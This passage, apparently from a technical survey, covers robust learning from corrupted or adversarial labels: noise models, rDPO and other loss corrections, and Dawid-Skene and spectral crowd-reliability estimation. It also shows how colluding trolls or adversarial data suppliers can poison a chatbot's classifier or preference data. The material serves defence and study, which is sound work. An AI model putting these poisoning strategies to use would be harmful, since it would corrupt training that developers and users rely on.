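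Konstantinov and colleagues' method compares every pair of sources by finding the candidate classifier whose error rate differs most between them. If that difference is small, the two sources count as close. The method keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the kept data in the usual way. Since most sources are honest, a corrupt source can pass this test only if it is close to at least one honest source, so it does little harm. The developer doesn't need to know ε in advance. They conclude that when ε is small, an honest participant learns more by sharing data with the group than by working alone, even though some members are malicious.

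They also proved that a developer can't get this guarantee if she merges all the data first, whichever robust example-level method she then uses. For any non-trivial set of classifiers, there is a problem that one of them solves perfectly but on which an adversary has more than a one in twenty chance of pushing the error above ε/(8(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.1 that is an error of 1.4%, and more data does not reduce it. The adversary controls whole sources in both this proof and the positive result, so the difference comes entirely from discarding the record of who sent each example.

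Knowing who sent each label doesn't remove the need for a long record from each sender. Konstantinov and colleagues showed that an adversary can still cause an error above ε/(8k), again with a probability of more than one in twenty, however many sources take part. Their method achieves an error of ε/√k, which is far above this limit, so how quickly longer records help is less clear for classifiers than for approval rates.

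These results guarantee very little for the twenty users with ten labels each. A large neural network can fit almost any ten labels. If two users labelled different messages, some version of the network will be right about every message one of them labelled and wrong about every message the other labelled. All users then look equally far apart, so the comparison can't separate trolls from helpers.

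The theory also assumes that honest sources draw their messages from the same distribution, which isn't true when users write their own messages. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for honest sources that draw from different distributions but agree on how to label messages. In that case, a learner can robustly find a separate classifier for each source, but not a single classifier for all of them.

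### When half or more of the sources are corrupt

These guarantees all require ε to be below 0.5, but in the twenty-user case it is exactly 0.5. The learner may then be unable to tell which half is honest, as in the earlier case of ten trolls who always lie. Qiao and Valiant mention that the learner can get around this by returning several candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, or by using a small amount of reliable data.

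*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, when each source supplies few examples and most sources may be unreliable. Its method returns a list of candidate models. For the twenty users, such a list might contain one classifier that fits the helpers and another that fits the trolls. The developer would still need some verified labels to pick the right one.

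*Defense via Consensus* (2026) considers a developer who adapts a language model using datasets from several known suppliers, some of them adversarial. It assumes that more suppliers teach the behaviour she wants than teach any single behaviour she doesn't want, which is a weaker condition than an honest majority. For example, the condition holds if four of ten suppliers teach the wanted skill, three promote one product and three promote another, but it fails if all six adversarial suppliers promote the same product.

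## Why most robust methods judge single examples

Long user records limit what an adversary can do, but most methods for learning from unreliable feedback don't use information about who sent it. They start from a *noise model*, an assumption about how false labels arise, and the standard noise models treat each label separately.

### What the noise models assume

Angluin and Laird studied the simplest model in 1988. Each label flips with the same probability ε, below one half, regardless of the message and independently of the other labels. Here ε is a share of examples, not of sources. True labels then outnumber false ones on every kind of message, so a learner with enough data can still find the right classifier. Accidental mislabeling fits this model. The ten part-time trolls in the chatbot case also roughly fit it, provided the developer hands out messages at random and looks at each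 label separately, because any one label then has a 40% chance of being false, regardless of the message.

Real errors depend more on the content. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues, 2013) lets the flip rate depend on the true class, which suits a hurried reader who labels abuse as safe more often than they label safe text as abuse. Other models also let the rate vary with the input, so it might be 5% for plain insults and 40% for irony. These models are harder to analyse, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) notes that earlier theory assumed rates that were uniform or depended only on the class.

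Valiant introduced a much harsher model, *malicious noise*, in 1985. With probability ε, an adversary replaces both the message and the label of an example with anything he likes. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that for almost any useful set of classifiers, no learner can then guarantee an error below ε/(1 − ε). Suppose 10% of the examples are malicious, and one message makes up a ninth of the honest examples, or 10% of all the data. The adversary makes all his examples copies of that message with the opposite label. The message then appears equally often with each label, so the learner has to guess which is right. If it guesses wrong, its error on honest data is one ninth, or about 11%.

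Huber's 1964 contamination model is slightly milder. It draws the data from a mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the honest distribution and Q can be any distribution. The bad points can be unlike anything in the honest data, but they can't depend on which honest points were drawn, whereas a malicious adversary can choose its points after seeing the honest ones. Both models cover coordinated trolls because they don't restrict what the false examples look like, but neither includes a variable for who sent each example.

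### Correcting the loss

Ordinary training can fail even under purely random flips. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* cites a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that a common class of training penalties can then produce classifiers little better than guessing. If the developer knows the flip rate, she can change the penalty so that the flips cancel out on average. Let L(y) be the usual penalty for the recorded label y, and L(not y) the penalty if the record had shown the opposite label. The corrected penalty is

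[(1 − ε)L(y) − εL(not y)] / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan and colleagues proposed a more general form for classifiers, with a separate rate for each class. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied the single-rate form to preferences. This is the rDPO method that gave almost no protection in *PoisonBench*.

The correction works because the corrected penalty equals, on average, the penalty the developer would get from the true label. If an example's true label is t, the recorded label is t with probability 1 − ε and the opposite with probability ε. Averaging the two corrected penalties with these weights cancels the terms in L(not t) and leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(t)/(1 − 2ε), which equals L(t).

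Individual false votes still do damage. In the earlier example with rewards of 2 and 1, a true vote had a strength of 0.27 and a false one 0.73. With ε = 0.1, the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε) = 0.125 to both, giving 0.39 and 0.86. Nine true votes and one false vote then produce a net pull of 0.27 per vote, the same as ten true votes without the correction. But the false vote pulls harder than before, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The method depends on true votes outnumbering false ones by the expected margin.

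rDPO also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs without noise, according to Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%, the share of false labels in the twenty-user case. If the same factor held for the developer's classifier, her 200 labels would be worth about eight clean ones. She could keep 100 true labels if she knew which ten users were helpers.

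In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using preference data with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The model's average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with clean data, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO. The test favoured rDPO because the simulated flips were exactly the kind it assumes. An older variant, conservative DPO, scored 0.83. Its loss, (1 − ε)L(y) + εL(not y), gives some weight to the opposite of each label instead of removing the effect of the flips.

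Developers rarely know ε. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this as the bottleneck for using such corrections in practice. Published estimates differ too much to establish the value of ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, while *PORT* (2026) cites studies that found errors in 20% to 40% of the preferences in commonly used datasets.

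*Symmetric losses* avoid the need to estimate the flip rate ε. A loss is symmetric if L(y) + L(not y) equals a constant C. If labels are flipped at random with probability ε, the average penalty is (1 − 2ε)L(t) + εC. For any ε below one half, the classifier that minimises this also minimises L(t). Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply such losses to preferences in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They prove that the learned reward still ranks answers in the right order, and show that this is enough to improve the chatbot.

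### When trolls choose one topic

Even an accurate overall flip rate gives no protection if the false labels are concentrated. Suppose 10% of all labels are false, and all the false ones concern one topic that makes up a sixth of the messages, so 60% of the labels on that topic are false. The developer sets ε = 0.1, which gives each recorded label a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and its opposite a weight of −0.125. On the targeted topic, the true label then gets an average weight of 0.4 × 1.125 − 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.375, while the wrong label gets 0.6 × 1.125 − 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.625.

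| Penalty, with ε set to 0.1 | Other topics: weight on true / wrong label | Targeted topic: weight on true / wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Conservative | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.42 / 0.58 |
| Corrected | 1.125 / −0.125 | 0.375 / 0.625 |

The classifier learns the trolls' answer under all three penalties. The correction makes this slightly worse because it pushes the classifier further towards the local majority label, which helps only where the majority is honest. A symmetric loss fails in the same way because 1 − 2ε is negative when ε is 0.6, so minimising the average penalty favours the wrong label.

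The formula would work if the developer knew the rate of false labels on the targeted topic. With ε = 0.6 there, the average weights are 1 for the true label and 0 for the wrong one. But she can't work out that rate from the labels alone. If 60% of them mark a message as safe, the false labels could be that 60% or the other 40%. To tell which, she needs other evidence, such as verified labels, similar messages on which nobody lied, or the records of the people who sent the labels. The records help if the same accounts also mislabel other topics, or if a few accounts supply an unusually large share of the labels on this one.

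Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for each comparison, and criticise earlier methods for assuming a fixed rate regardless of content. If the estimated rate exceeds one half, training reverses the recorded preference. The estimate depends on the length of the answers, their probability under the language model, and the difference between their rewards. These features are suited to catching mistakes by a tired annotator comparing two long answers, but none of them identifies a topic that trolls have picked. Xu and colleagues list malicious changes to annotations among the causes of flips, but their estimate does not consider who made the choice.

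### Trusting the examples that fit

Another group of methods measures how well each label fits what the model has learned so far. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early in training a false label often has a high loss, or training penalty. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) includes a simple version for preferences, which fits the reward to whichever fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons gives the best fit and ignores the rest.

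*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to simulated robots that learn from choices between two clips of their behaviour. RIME drops a choice if its loss exceeds a threshold that changes during training. If the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the choice and trains on the reversed version.

With 10,000 comparisons, a robot arm trained this way learned to press a button in 99.9% of attempts when 10% of the choices were wrong, but in only 39% when 30% were wrong. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the 39% to 80%. Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' choices disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 comparisons. The result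 with students is better evidence than results with simulated errors, although none of the students was trying to mislead the robot.

R³M keeps every comparison but limits the influence of surprising ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) add a separate term δ for each comparison to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the predicted probability of the recorded choice becomes σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected) + δ). Training adds a penalty of λ|δ|, which keeps δ at zero unless the rewards predict the recorded choice poorly. At the optimal δ, no comparison can pull on the rewards with a strength above λ. With λ = 0.3 and rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B, a true vote for A still has a strength of 0.27, but the strength of a false vote for B falls from 0.73 to 0.30.

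Bukharin and colleagues discuss malicious annotators who mark hate speech as acceptable, but R³M gives every comparison a separate δ, so it treats fifty inverted votes from one person as fifty unrelated errors. Its error bound is also poorly suited to trolls, because it contains a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of corrupted comparisons among n. This term shrinks to zero only if s grows more slowly than n, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If trolls make up a fixed share of users, s/n stays the same however much data the developer collects.

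*Soft bootstrapping*, which Ju and colleagues tested as an example-level baseline, replaces the recorded label with a blend of that label and the model's own prediction, rather than changing the label's influence. Suppose a user marks a message as safe, the model gives "safe" a probability of 10%, and the recorded label has a weight of 0.8. The new target for "safe" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

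All of these methods assume that the classifier gives false labels a low probability, but on the targeted topic it doesn't. Once it has fitted the data there, it gives the trolls' answer a probability of 60%. A false label then has a loss of 0.51 and a true one has a loss of 0.92, so a method that discards high-loss examples discards the true labels first.

### How far the example-level focus goes

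Ju and colleagues wrote in 2022 that much of the research on noisy labels treats the noise as random or dependent on the input and does not model the annotators, though they named a 2019 paper by Tanno and colleagues as an exception. More recent overviews describe the same pattern. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) sorts the methods into four groups: network architectures that estimate flip rates, regularisation that discourages memorising, robust losses, and selection of clean samples. None of these, as described there, requires knowing who gave a label. Xu and colleagues divide robust preference learning into fitting a noise model, selecting or reweighting samples, and using robust losses.

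The newer DPO variants that *PORT* lists also act on single labels or pairs. One adjusts its label smoothing to the estimated noise, another filters out pairs with a small reward margin, and a third limits the influence of outlying pairs. *PORT* itself reweights individual tokens within each example.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that robust methods in preference-based robotics also work mainly on individual comparisons. They propose a source-level method themselves, so they have a reason to stress this gap, and all these overviews are background sections rather than systematic counts. But the formulas of rDPO, R³M, RIME and Xu and colleagues' method support the same conclusion, since none has a variable for the person giving feedback. Ju and colleagues' claim therefore holds for research described as robust learning.

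Crowdsourcing research is an exception to the focus on single examples. Since Dawid and Skene's work in 1979, researchers have estimated each worker's reliability from the answers that several workers give to the same questions. Hosseini and colleagues describe later methods that do this for comparisons and can detect a worker who consistently reverses them. Researchers have also begun to apply this approach to language models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each annotator and uses the scores to weight each preference in training.

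### Why the sender is missing

The most practical reason is that many public datasets don't record who gave each answer. Anthropic's helpful–harmless dataset, on which Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO, contains pairs of chosen and rejected conversations with no annotator codes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset derives its preferences from the vote totals of Reddit comments, which don't show how each person voted. Some datasets do record who gave each answer. OpenAI's comparisons of summaries include a code for each worker, and PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, links its ratings to about 1,500 pseudonymous participants.

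The classic crowdsourcing methods require a record of who gave each label, and they also require labels from several people for each question. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* reports that very few public datasets include several people's labels for the same question. If a publisher collects five labels per message but releases only the majority vote, nobody can later find out whether the same three accounts made up the majority in every close vote.

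Researchers who have no record of who sent each label usually take clean data and flip some of the labels at random. A source-level method can't identify bad sources in such data, because the false labels have no common author. Research on attacks also tends to focus on examples rather than sources. Yang and colleagues name two common attack models for offline RLHF, flipping existing labels and adding poisoned comparisons, and both measure an attack by the number of examples it changes or adds.

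Independence also makes the mathematics easier. If each of 200 labels has a 40% chance of being false, independently of the others, the share of false labels has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If the labels instead come from twenty users with ten labels each, and each user has an even chance of being a troll who lies 80% of the time, the expected share is still 40%, but its standard deviation is 9.2 points, as large as with 29 independent labels. Treating these labels as independent would greatly underestimate the uncertainty. Accounting for the dependence requires assumptions about how many people there are, how much each contributes and how they differ.

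These reasons explain why researchers ignore the sender, but they apply less to a developer, who has the original logs and can keep the sender's code. A developer may have other reasons to ignore the sender. Many chatbot users leave too few ratings to form a record. Storing a person's ratings together also reveals more about that person than storing each rating separately. And a troll with a bad record can easily open a new account and start again without one.

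If all sources contribute equally, trolls who make up a share ε of the sources control a share ε of the examples. A method that tolerates any corruption in a share ε of the examples therefore also tolerates those trolls, and the developer needs no record of who sent what. This argument doesn't extend to rDPO or symmetric losses, whose guarantees cover only random flips. It also fails if trolls send more examples than honest users. If three of the twenty users send forty labels each and the rest send ten, those three are 15% of the users but supply 41% of the labels. A cap on the number of labels per account would fix that.

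The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it covers attacks that trolls can't carry out. An adversary who controls examples can spread false labels over all the records and leave each nearly clean, whereas a troll can put them only in his own. A developer who ignores this difference gives up the reduction in error from ε to about ε/√k.

### When to judge the example

Judging single examples makes sense when the error is caused by the example itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several common errors in preference data. People favour long answers, prefer fluent answers that are wrong, and disagree where helpfulness conflicts with safety. Most annotators share the first two tendencies, so controlling for length and checking facts are better remedies than giving each annotator a trust score. The textbook also lists an error that comes from the annotator, which is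 applying standards that change over time.

Example-level methods are also the sensible choice when each source sends only one or two ratings, when the developer has deleted the sources' identities, or when the corruption happened after collection. If an intruder alters 5% of the labels in a stored file, the altered labels will be scattered across honest people's records, and a source-level method might blame those people.

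A developer can also combine the two approaches. If a part-time troll lies a fifth of the time, rejecting the whole account discards the 80% of its labels that are true. The developer can instead use the account's record to decide how suspicious to be, then check each of its labels against the classifier.

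## Estimating trust from shared questions and verified answers

In the earlier calculations, the developer judged each user by how often their labels conflicted with a classifier whose accuracy she knew. She doesn't need the classifier if several users label the same messages, because people who answer correctly agree with one another. But people who coordinate their lies agree too, so agreement alone doesn't show which group is right. She has to assume that reliable people outnumber the liars, or verify some answers herself.

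### Dawid and Skene's procedure

Doctors had this problem long before chatbot developers did. Several clinicians assess the same patient, their notes conflict, and nobody knows the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates anyway. *DAiSEE* (2016), which presents a set of video clips labelled for boredom and engagement, sets out the procedure in steps that carry over directly to the developer's messages:

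1. Guess the correct label for each message, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each user's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Step 3 needs a rule for combining votes from people of different accuracy. Suppose a user is right with probability p on every message. The user marks an unsafe message as unsafe with probability p, and a safe one as unsafe with probability 1 − p. A vote for "unsafe" therefore multiplies the odds that the message is unsafe by p/(1 − p). If users err independently, the developer can multiply these factors together or, equivalently, add their logarithms. Each user's vote then has the weight

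w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Three users with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 get weights of 2.2, 2.2 and −2.2. Suppose the first and third mark a message as safe and the second marks it as unsafe. A majority vote gives "safe". In the weighted vote, the first two users cancel out, and because the third is a habitual liar, that user's vote for "safe" counts as 2.2 in favour of "unsafe". If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now nine to one that the message is unsafe. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero, and one person who is right 99% of the time outweighs eleven people who are right 60% of the time.

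The procedure works well on the twenty users if they all label the same ten messages. On about nine of these, at least one of the ten trolls tells the truth, so the correct label gets at least eleven of the twenty votes. On the other one, all ten trolls lie and the vote is tied. The developer sets the tie aside and compares each user's labels with the majority's on the other nine messages. Each helper matches the majority on all nine, and the average troll on two. A perfect record would give an infinite weight, so she adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. Helpers then get a weight of 2.3 and the average troll gets −1.0. On the tied message, the helpers' votes add 23 to the true label. The trolls vote for the false label, but because their weights are negative on average, their votes add about ten more to the true one. She now has all ten labels right,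 and another round doesn't change them.

She used 200 labels on just ten messages to reach that accuracy. If she instead collected five labels on each of forty messages, a majority vote would be wrong on about 30% of them. If she also knew each user's accuracy, the weighted vote would be wrong on only about 0.1%. The purpose of estimating accuracy from the labels is to bring the error rate closer to that lower figure.

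Dawid and Skene's full model gives each person a separate error rate for each true answer. This matters when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of messages are safe, a user who marks everything as safe without reading is right 90% of the time, and the formula above would give that user a weight of 2.2. With separate rates, the developer can see that the user says "safe" just as often when the message is unsafe, so the vote carries no information. Deleting everyone who always says "safe" would be a poor alternative, because about a third of honest users who rate ten messages would see no unsafe ones and would have the same record.

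Researchers still use the method, now sometimes with machines as the annotators. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a version of it to an AI system that reads each pathology slide several times from different views. The procedure identified the system's main mistakes, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without being given any correct answers.

### Reading accuracy from a table of agreement

Dawid and Skene described their procedure as slow but sure. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) warn in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* that its result depends heavily on the starting guess. Spectral methods avoid this dependence by using the pattern of agreement across the whole crowd.

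Take two users with accuracies p₁ and p₂ who err independently. The share of messages on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is on average (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). For the three users above, this score is 0.64 for the two accurate ones and −0.64 for each of them paired with the liar. Multiplying the first user's two scores and dividing by the score of the other pair gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64 × (−0.64) / (−0.64) = 0.64.

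So 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first user is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Without knowing any correct answers, the developer has found how informative the user is, but not whether the user tells the truth.

Two users are too few for this calculation. If they agree on 82% of messages, both could be right 90% of the time, or one could be perfect and the other right 82% of the time. With hundreds of users, the developer makes a table of every pair's score. Apart from random variation, each entry is the product of two numbers, one for each user in the pair. The table's leading eigenvector is the list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table, and a computer can find it quickly.

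*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) applies this idea to readers who vote comments up or down, but compares comments instead of readers. The score for each pair of comments is the number of readers who rated both the same way minus the number who rated them differently. A reader with accuracy p adds (2p − 1)² to the score on average if both comments are abusive or neither is, and subtracts the same amount if only one is. The leading eigenvector of the matrix of scores then splits the comments into two groups. Because the amount is squared, habitual liars also help to separate the groups, and a troll who can choose only an error rate does the most harm by voting at random.

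The developer still has to learn which group contains the abuse. Ghosh and colleagues require her to know one reader who is right more than half the time, but not how much more. If the grouping is correct and that reader is right 60% of the time, she can identify the abusive group from a hundred of the reader's votes with about 97% probability.

Karger and colleagues reach a similar result by alternating between two updates. Each round first updates the belief about each message by adding up the votes on it, weighted by the current trust in each worker. It then updates the trust in each worker by comparing their votes with the current beliefs. The weight of a worker's vote on one message depends only on that worker's votes on other messages, so a vote can't increase its own weight.

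They measure the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)² over workers, where p is the probability that a worker labels a message correctly. If 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess, q is 0.3. Their method needs a number of labels per message proportional to 1/q, and no method can do better than that by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Majority voting can need a number proportional to 1/q². At q = 0.3, 1/q is about 3.3 and 1/q² is about 11.

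The gain disappears if there are too few labels per message or per worker. With ℓ labels per message and r messages per worker, the method beats majority voting only if (ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² is above 1. Below that, additional rounds make the answers worse. With q at 0.68 for her users, the developer's plan of forty messages with five labels each gives a value of about 17. This should put her well above the threshold, although the proof requires far more than forty messages. In a test with 28 paid workers who compared colours, q was about 0.175. The formula predicted that the method would overtake majority voting at about five labels per question, but it took about eight.

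### Why agreement can't show who is right

The choice between 90% and 10% in the three-user example comes from a symmetry in the data. Reversing every correct answer and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of the labels unchanged. A user who is right 90% of the time labels an unsafe message "unsafe" with probability 0.9, which is also the probability that a user who is right 10% of the time gives that label to a safe message. As Karger and colleagues note, the two cases are statistically identical, so more labels can't separate them.

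The starting guess determines which of the two solutions Dawid and Skene's procedure reaches. Suppose the three users have accuracies of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The procedure starts from the majority vote, which favors the liars, and typically settles on their side, giving each liar a weight of 2.2 and the honest user a weight of −2.2. The developer can't detect the error from the output, because two honest users and one liar would produce the same figures except for the labels.

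She can rule out the reversed solution by assuming a *reliable majority*, meaning that dependable sources outnumber those who systematically answer the wrong way. Karger and colleagues make this precise by requiring the average accuracy to exceed one half. People who guess don't count on either side. Five helpers, fourteen guessers and one constant liar have an average accuracy of 60%, so they meet the condition even though only a quarter of them are helpful. The original twenty users also average 60%, but they would fail if their ten trolls lied every time.

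As another justification, Karger and colleagues define the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd believes. That definition suits a question such as which of two colours looks closer to a third, but it doesn't suit a case where trolls have marked a threat as safe.

Information from outside the crowd also breaks the symmetry. If the developer knows from other records that about 10% of messages are abusive, she can reject a solution in which 90% are abusive.

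### When sources copy one another

A reliable majority is not enough if the unreliable sources copy one another. Suppose seven accounts label the same messages, half of which are safe. Four belong to honest people who are each right 80% of the time. One person runs the other three, picks a label at random for each message and enters it from all three accounts. The developer runs the simplified version of the procedure in *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), which commits to the most likely label in each round.

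In the first majority vote, the three copies need only one honest person to agree with them, so they match the majority on 79% of messages. The honest people match it on 71%. This gives the copies a combined weight of 4.1, compared with 3.5 for the four honest people, so in the next round the copies win every vote, even when all four honest people oppose them. The procedure then estimates that the copies are always right and that the honest people are guessing.

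A better starting guess wouldn't fix this, because under the model the wrong solution makes the data about three times as probable per message as the right one. The model assumes that accounts err independently, and three independent accounts would rarely agree every time unless they were all accurate.

In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) assume that most workers are honest and look for workers with unusual labelling records, without assuming anything about how adversaries answer. Their simpler score splits one penalty point equally among everyone who labelled a disputed message "safe", and another among everyone who labelled it "unsafe". If the vote is four to one, each majority voter gets a quarter of a point and the dissenter gets a whole point. A worker's score is their average penalty over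 the disputed messages they labelled.

Jagabathula and colleagues show that colluders can defeat this score even if they are a small share of the crowd. Suppose 100 honest users label nine messages each, so that 300 messages get three correct labels apiece. Five trolls then each add a false label to every message. They are under 5% of users, but they outnumber the honest users five to three on each message. Each honest user gets an average penalty of a third of a point and each troll gets a fifth, so a developer who removes the users with the highest penalties will remove honest ones.

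Their other score assigns a full point to one person on each side of a disputed message, with the points spread as evenly as possible, then adds up each person's points instead of averaging them. In the example, the 300 points for the true labels can be spread over 100 honest users, at three each, while the 300 points for the false labels must be split among only five trolls, at sixty each. However, the total also rises for an honest person who labels many disputed messages. In simulations, this score worked better when adversaries labelled many items, and the averaged one worked better when they labelled few.

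Using these scores to remove up to ten workers improved the accuracy of six standard label-combining methods by 9.8% on average across five real crowdsourcing datasets. These datasets came from ordinary crowds rather than staged attacks, so the result is better evidence about odd or careless workers than about organised trolls. Jagabathula and colleagues also prove that, even if all honest workers are perfect, colluders can make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest workers, and no method can then do better than a coin toss on some messages.

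Methods vary greatly in how many colluders they can withstand. Ghosh and colleagues prove that their method tolerates a very small fraction. If honest raters never make mistakes, five colluders for every hundred honest raters add 30 percentage points to the guaranteed limit on the error. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method, in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018), allows almost half the crowd to collude in any way. It requires at least two more than half the workers, or twelve of the twenty users, to be right most of the time and to err independently.

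Their method relies on the product pattern in the table of agreement. Reliable workers fit this pattern, while colluders usually agree with one another more than their accuracies explain. The method looks for a solution in which more than half the workers fit the pattern and do better than chance, and they prove that at most one such solution exists. But halving the guaranteed error in the estimated accuracies takes about 256 times as many shared questions. Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, also fit the product pattern, filtering out extreme values as they do so.

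### Check questions

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a majority can verify some answers. The most direct way to use these *verified labels* is to ask each user questions whose answers she already knows. Suppose she asks 20 yes-or-no questions and the pass mark is 14. A user who is right 90% of the time has a 99.8% chance of passing, and one who guesses has a 6% chance.

| User's accuracy | Chance of passing with 14 of 20 | Chance of passing with 17 of 20 |
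|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 87% |
| 80% | 91% | 41% |
| 60% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% (guessing) | 6% | 0.1% |

The lower mark keeps out guessers but lets through 91% of users who know the answers but lie a fifth of the time. The higher mark stops more than half of these users, but it also turns away one in eight users who are right 90% of the time. Only a longer check can reduce both errors. A pass mark also wastes information, because it treats a user who gets two answers right out of twenty the same as one who gets ten. The weight formula would ignore the second user, a guesser, and learn from the first, a liar, by reversing his answers.

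Twenty questions are a lot to ask of users who supply only ten labels each. The developer needs far fewer verified labels if she combines them with shared questions, because she doesn't have to test each user separately. Agreement on the shared questions already narrows the possibilities to two mirror-image solutions, so she only has to choose between them. If one solution has 90% of the labels right and the other has 10%, checking them against three verified messages identifies the right one 97% of the time.

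*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses an anchor of this kind. It runs Dawid and Skene's procedure on labels from two language models that classify code comments, and starts it from 400 human labels. The rate at which two annotators agree is a single number, which isn't enough to determine both of their accuracies. The human labels therefore have to help determine those accuracies as well as choose between mirror-image solutions.

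Some tasks have no single correct answer to check. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, give the example of translating a paragraph, which people can do equally well in different ways. Choosing between two good chatbot answers has the same problem. The developer can write check questions where one answer is plainly wrong, but a user who passes them may still vote dishonestly when two answers are close in quality.

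### When reliable raters are a minority

Steinhardt and colleagues show that a developer can find good items even if most raters are adversaries who collude and know how honest raters behave. Suppose she wants to pick the best tenth of a large set of chatbot answers, and only 30% of her raters are reliable. She gives each rater a random selection of the answers and rates a few herself.

The reliable raters roughly agree on which answers are best, so they form one group containing 30% of the crowd. The adversaries may form groups of the same size, but at most three such groups can fit into the crowd without overlapping. The developer can compare each large group's favourites with her own ratings and keep the group that matches best. She needs her own ratings when reliable raters are in the minority, because an adversary could build a fake group that copies the honest group's pattern of ratings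 but shuffles which answers receive them, and nothing in the raters' data would distinguish the two groups.

Finding the groups is the hard part, because two raters who each see a small random selection of answers will probably have none in common. The method therefore chooses a set of favourite answers for all raters at once, fitting each rater's set to the ratings they gave, while a penalty limits how many different tastes the whole crowd can have. Every rater gets the same number of favourites. Otherwise, a troll who gave top marks to half the answers would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only the best tenth.

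The developer then scores each rater's list of favourites against her own ratings. She averages the best-scoring 30% of lists and turns the average into a final selection.

The guarantee rests on three main assumptions. The developer assigns answers at random, reliable raters err independently, and they rank answers in roughly the same order as she does. Some may be harsher than others. Let α be the share of reliable raters, β the share of answers she wants to select, and t the loss in average quality that she accepts. When there are as many raters as answers, the required numbers of ratings are of the order of

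1 / (βα³t⁴) for each rater, and log(1/(αβt)) / (βt²) for the developer.

Neither number depends on how many raters there are, so a developer with a million raters has no more to check than one with ten thousand. But with α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and t = 0.1, and ignoring the unknown constants, each rater would have to supply 3.7 million ratings and the developer about 5,800. Steinhardt and colleagues say the first figure is probably not optimal and suggest, without proof, that a formula giving about 1,200 here might be achievable. The result shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but it doesn't give practical numbers of ratings for the twenty users.

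### Short lists and a little trusted data

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) turned this approach into a general theory in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume that a share α of the data is genuine, possibly well under half, and that the rest can be anything. No method can then guarantee that a single answer is good, so *list-decodable learning* returns a short list of answers that includes a good one, as the regression method described earlier does. The list's length depends on α, not on how much data the developer collects.

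*Semi-verified learning* adds a small set of data that the developer knows to be genuine and uses it to find the right answer on the list. This takes far less verified data than learning from scratch. Suppose the list contains one abuse classifier that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 60% of the time. The better one will score higher on thirty verified messages with a probability above 99%, even though thirty messages are too few to train a good classifier.

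In the basic theory, α is a fraction of data points. A developer can make it a fraction of users by treating each user's whole record as one point, but the records must then be long enough for honest ones to resemble each other.

The verified data also has to cover the subjects on which the candidates differ, such as the religious group in the earlier example.

### Comparing each source with a reference set

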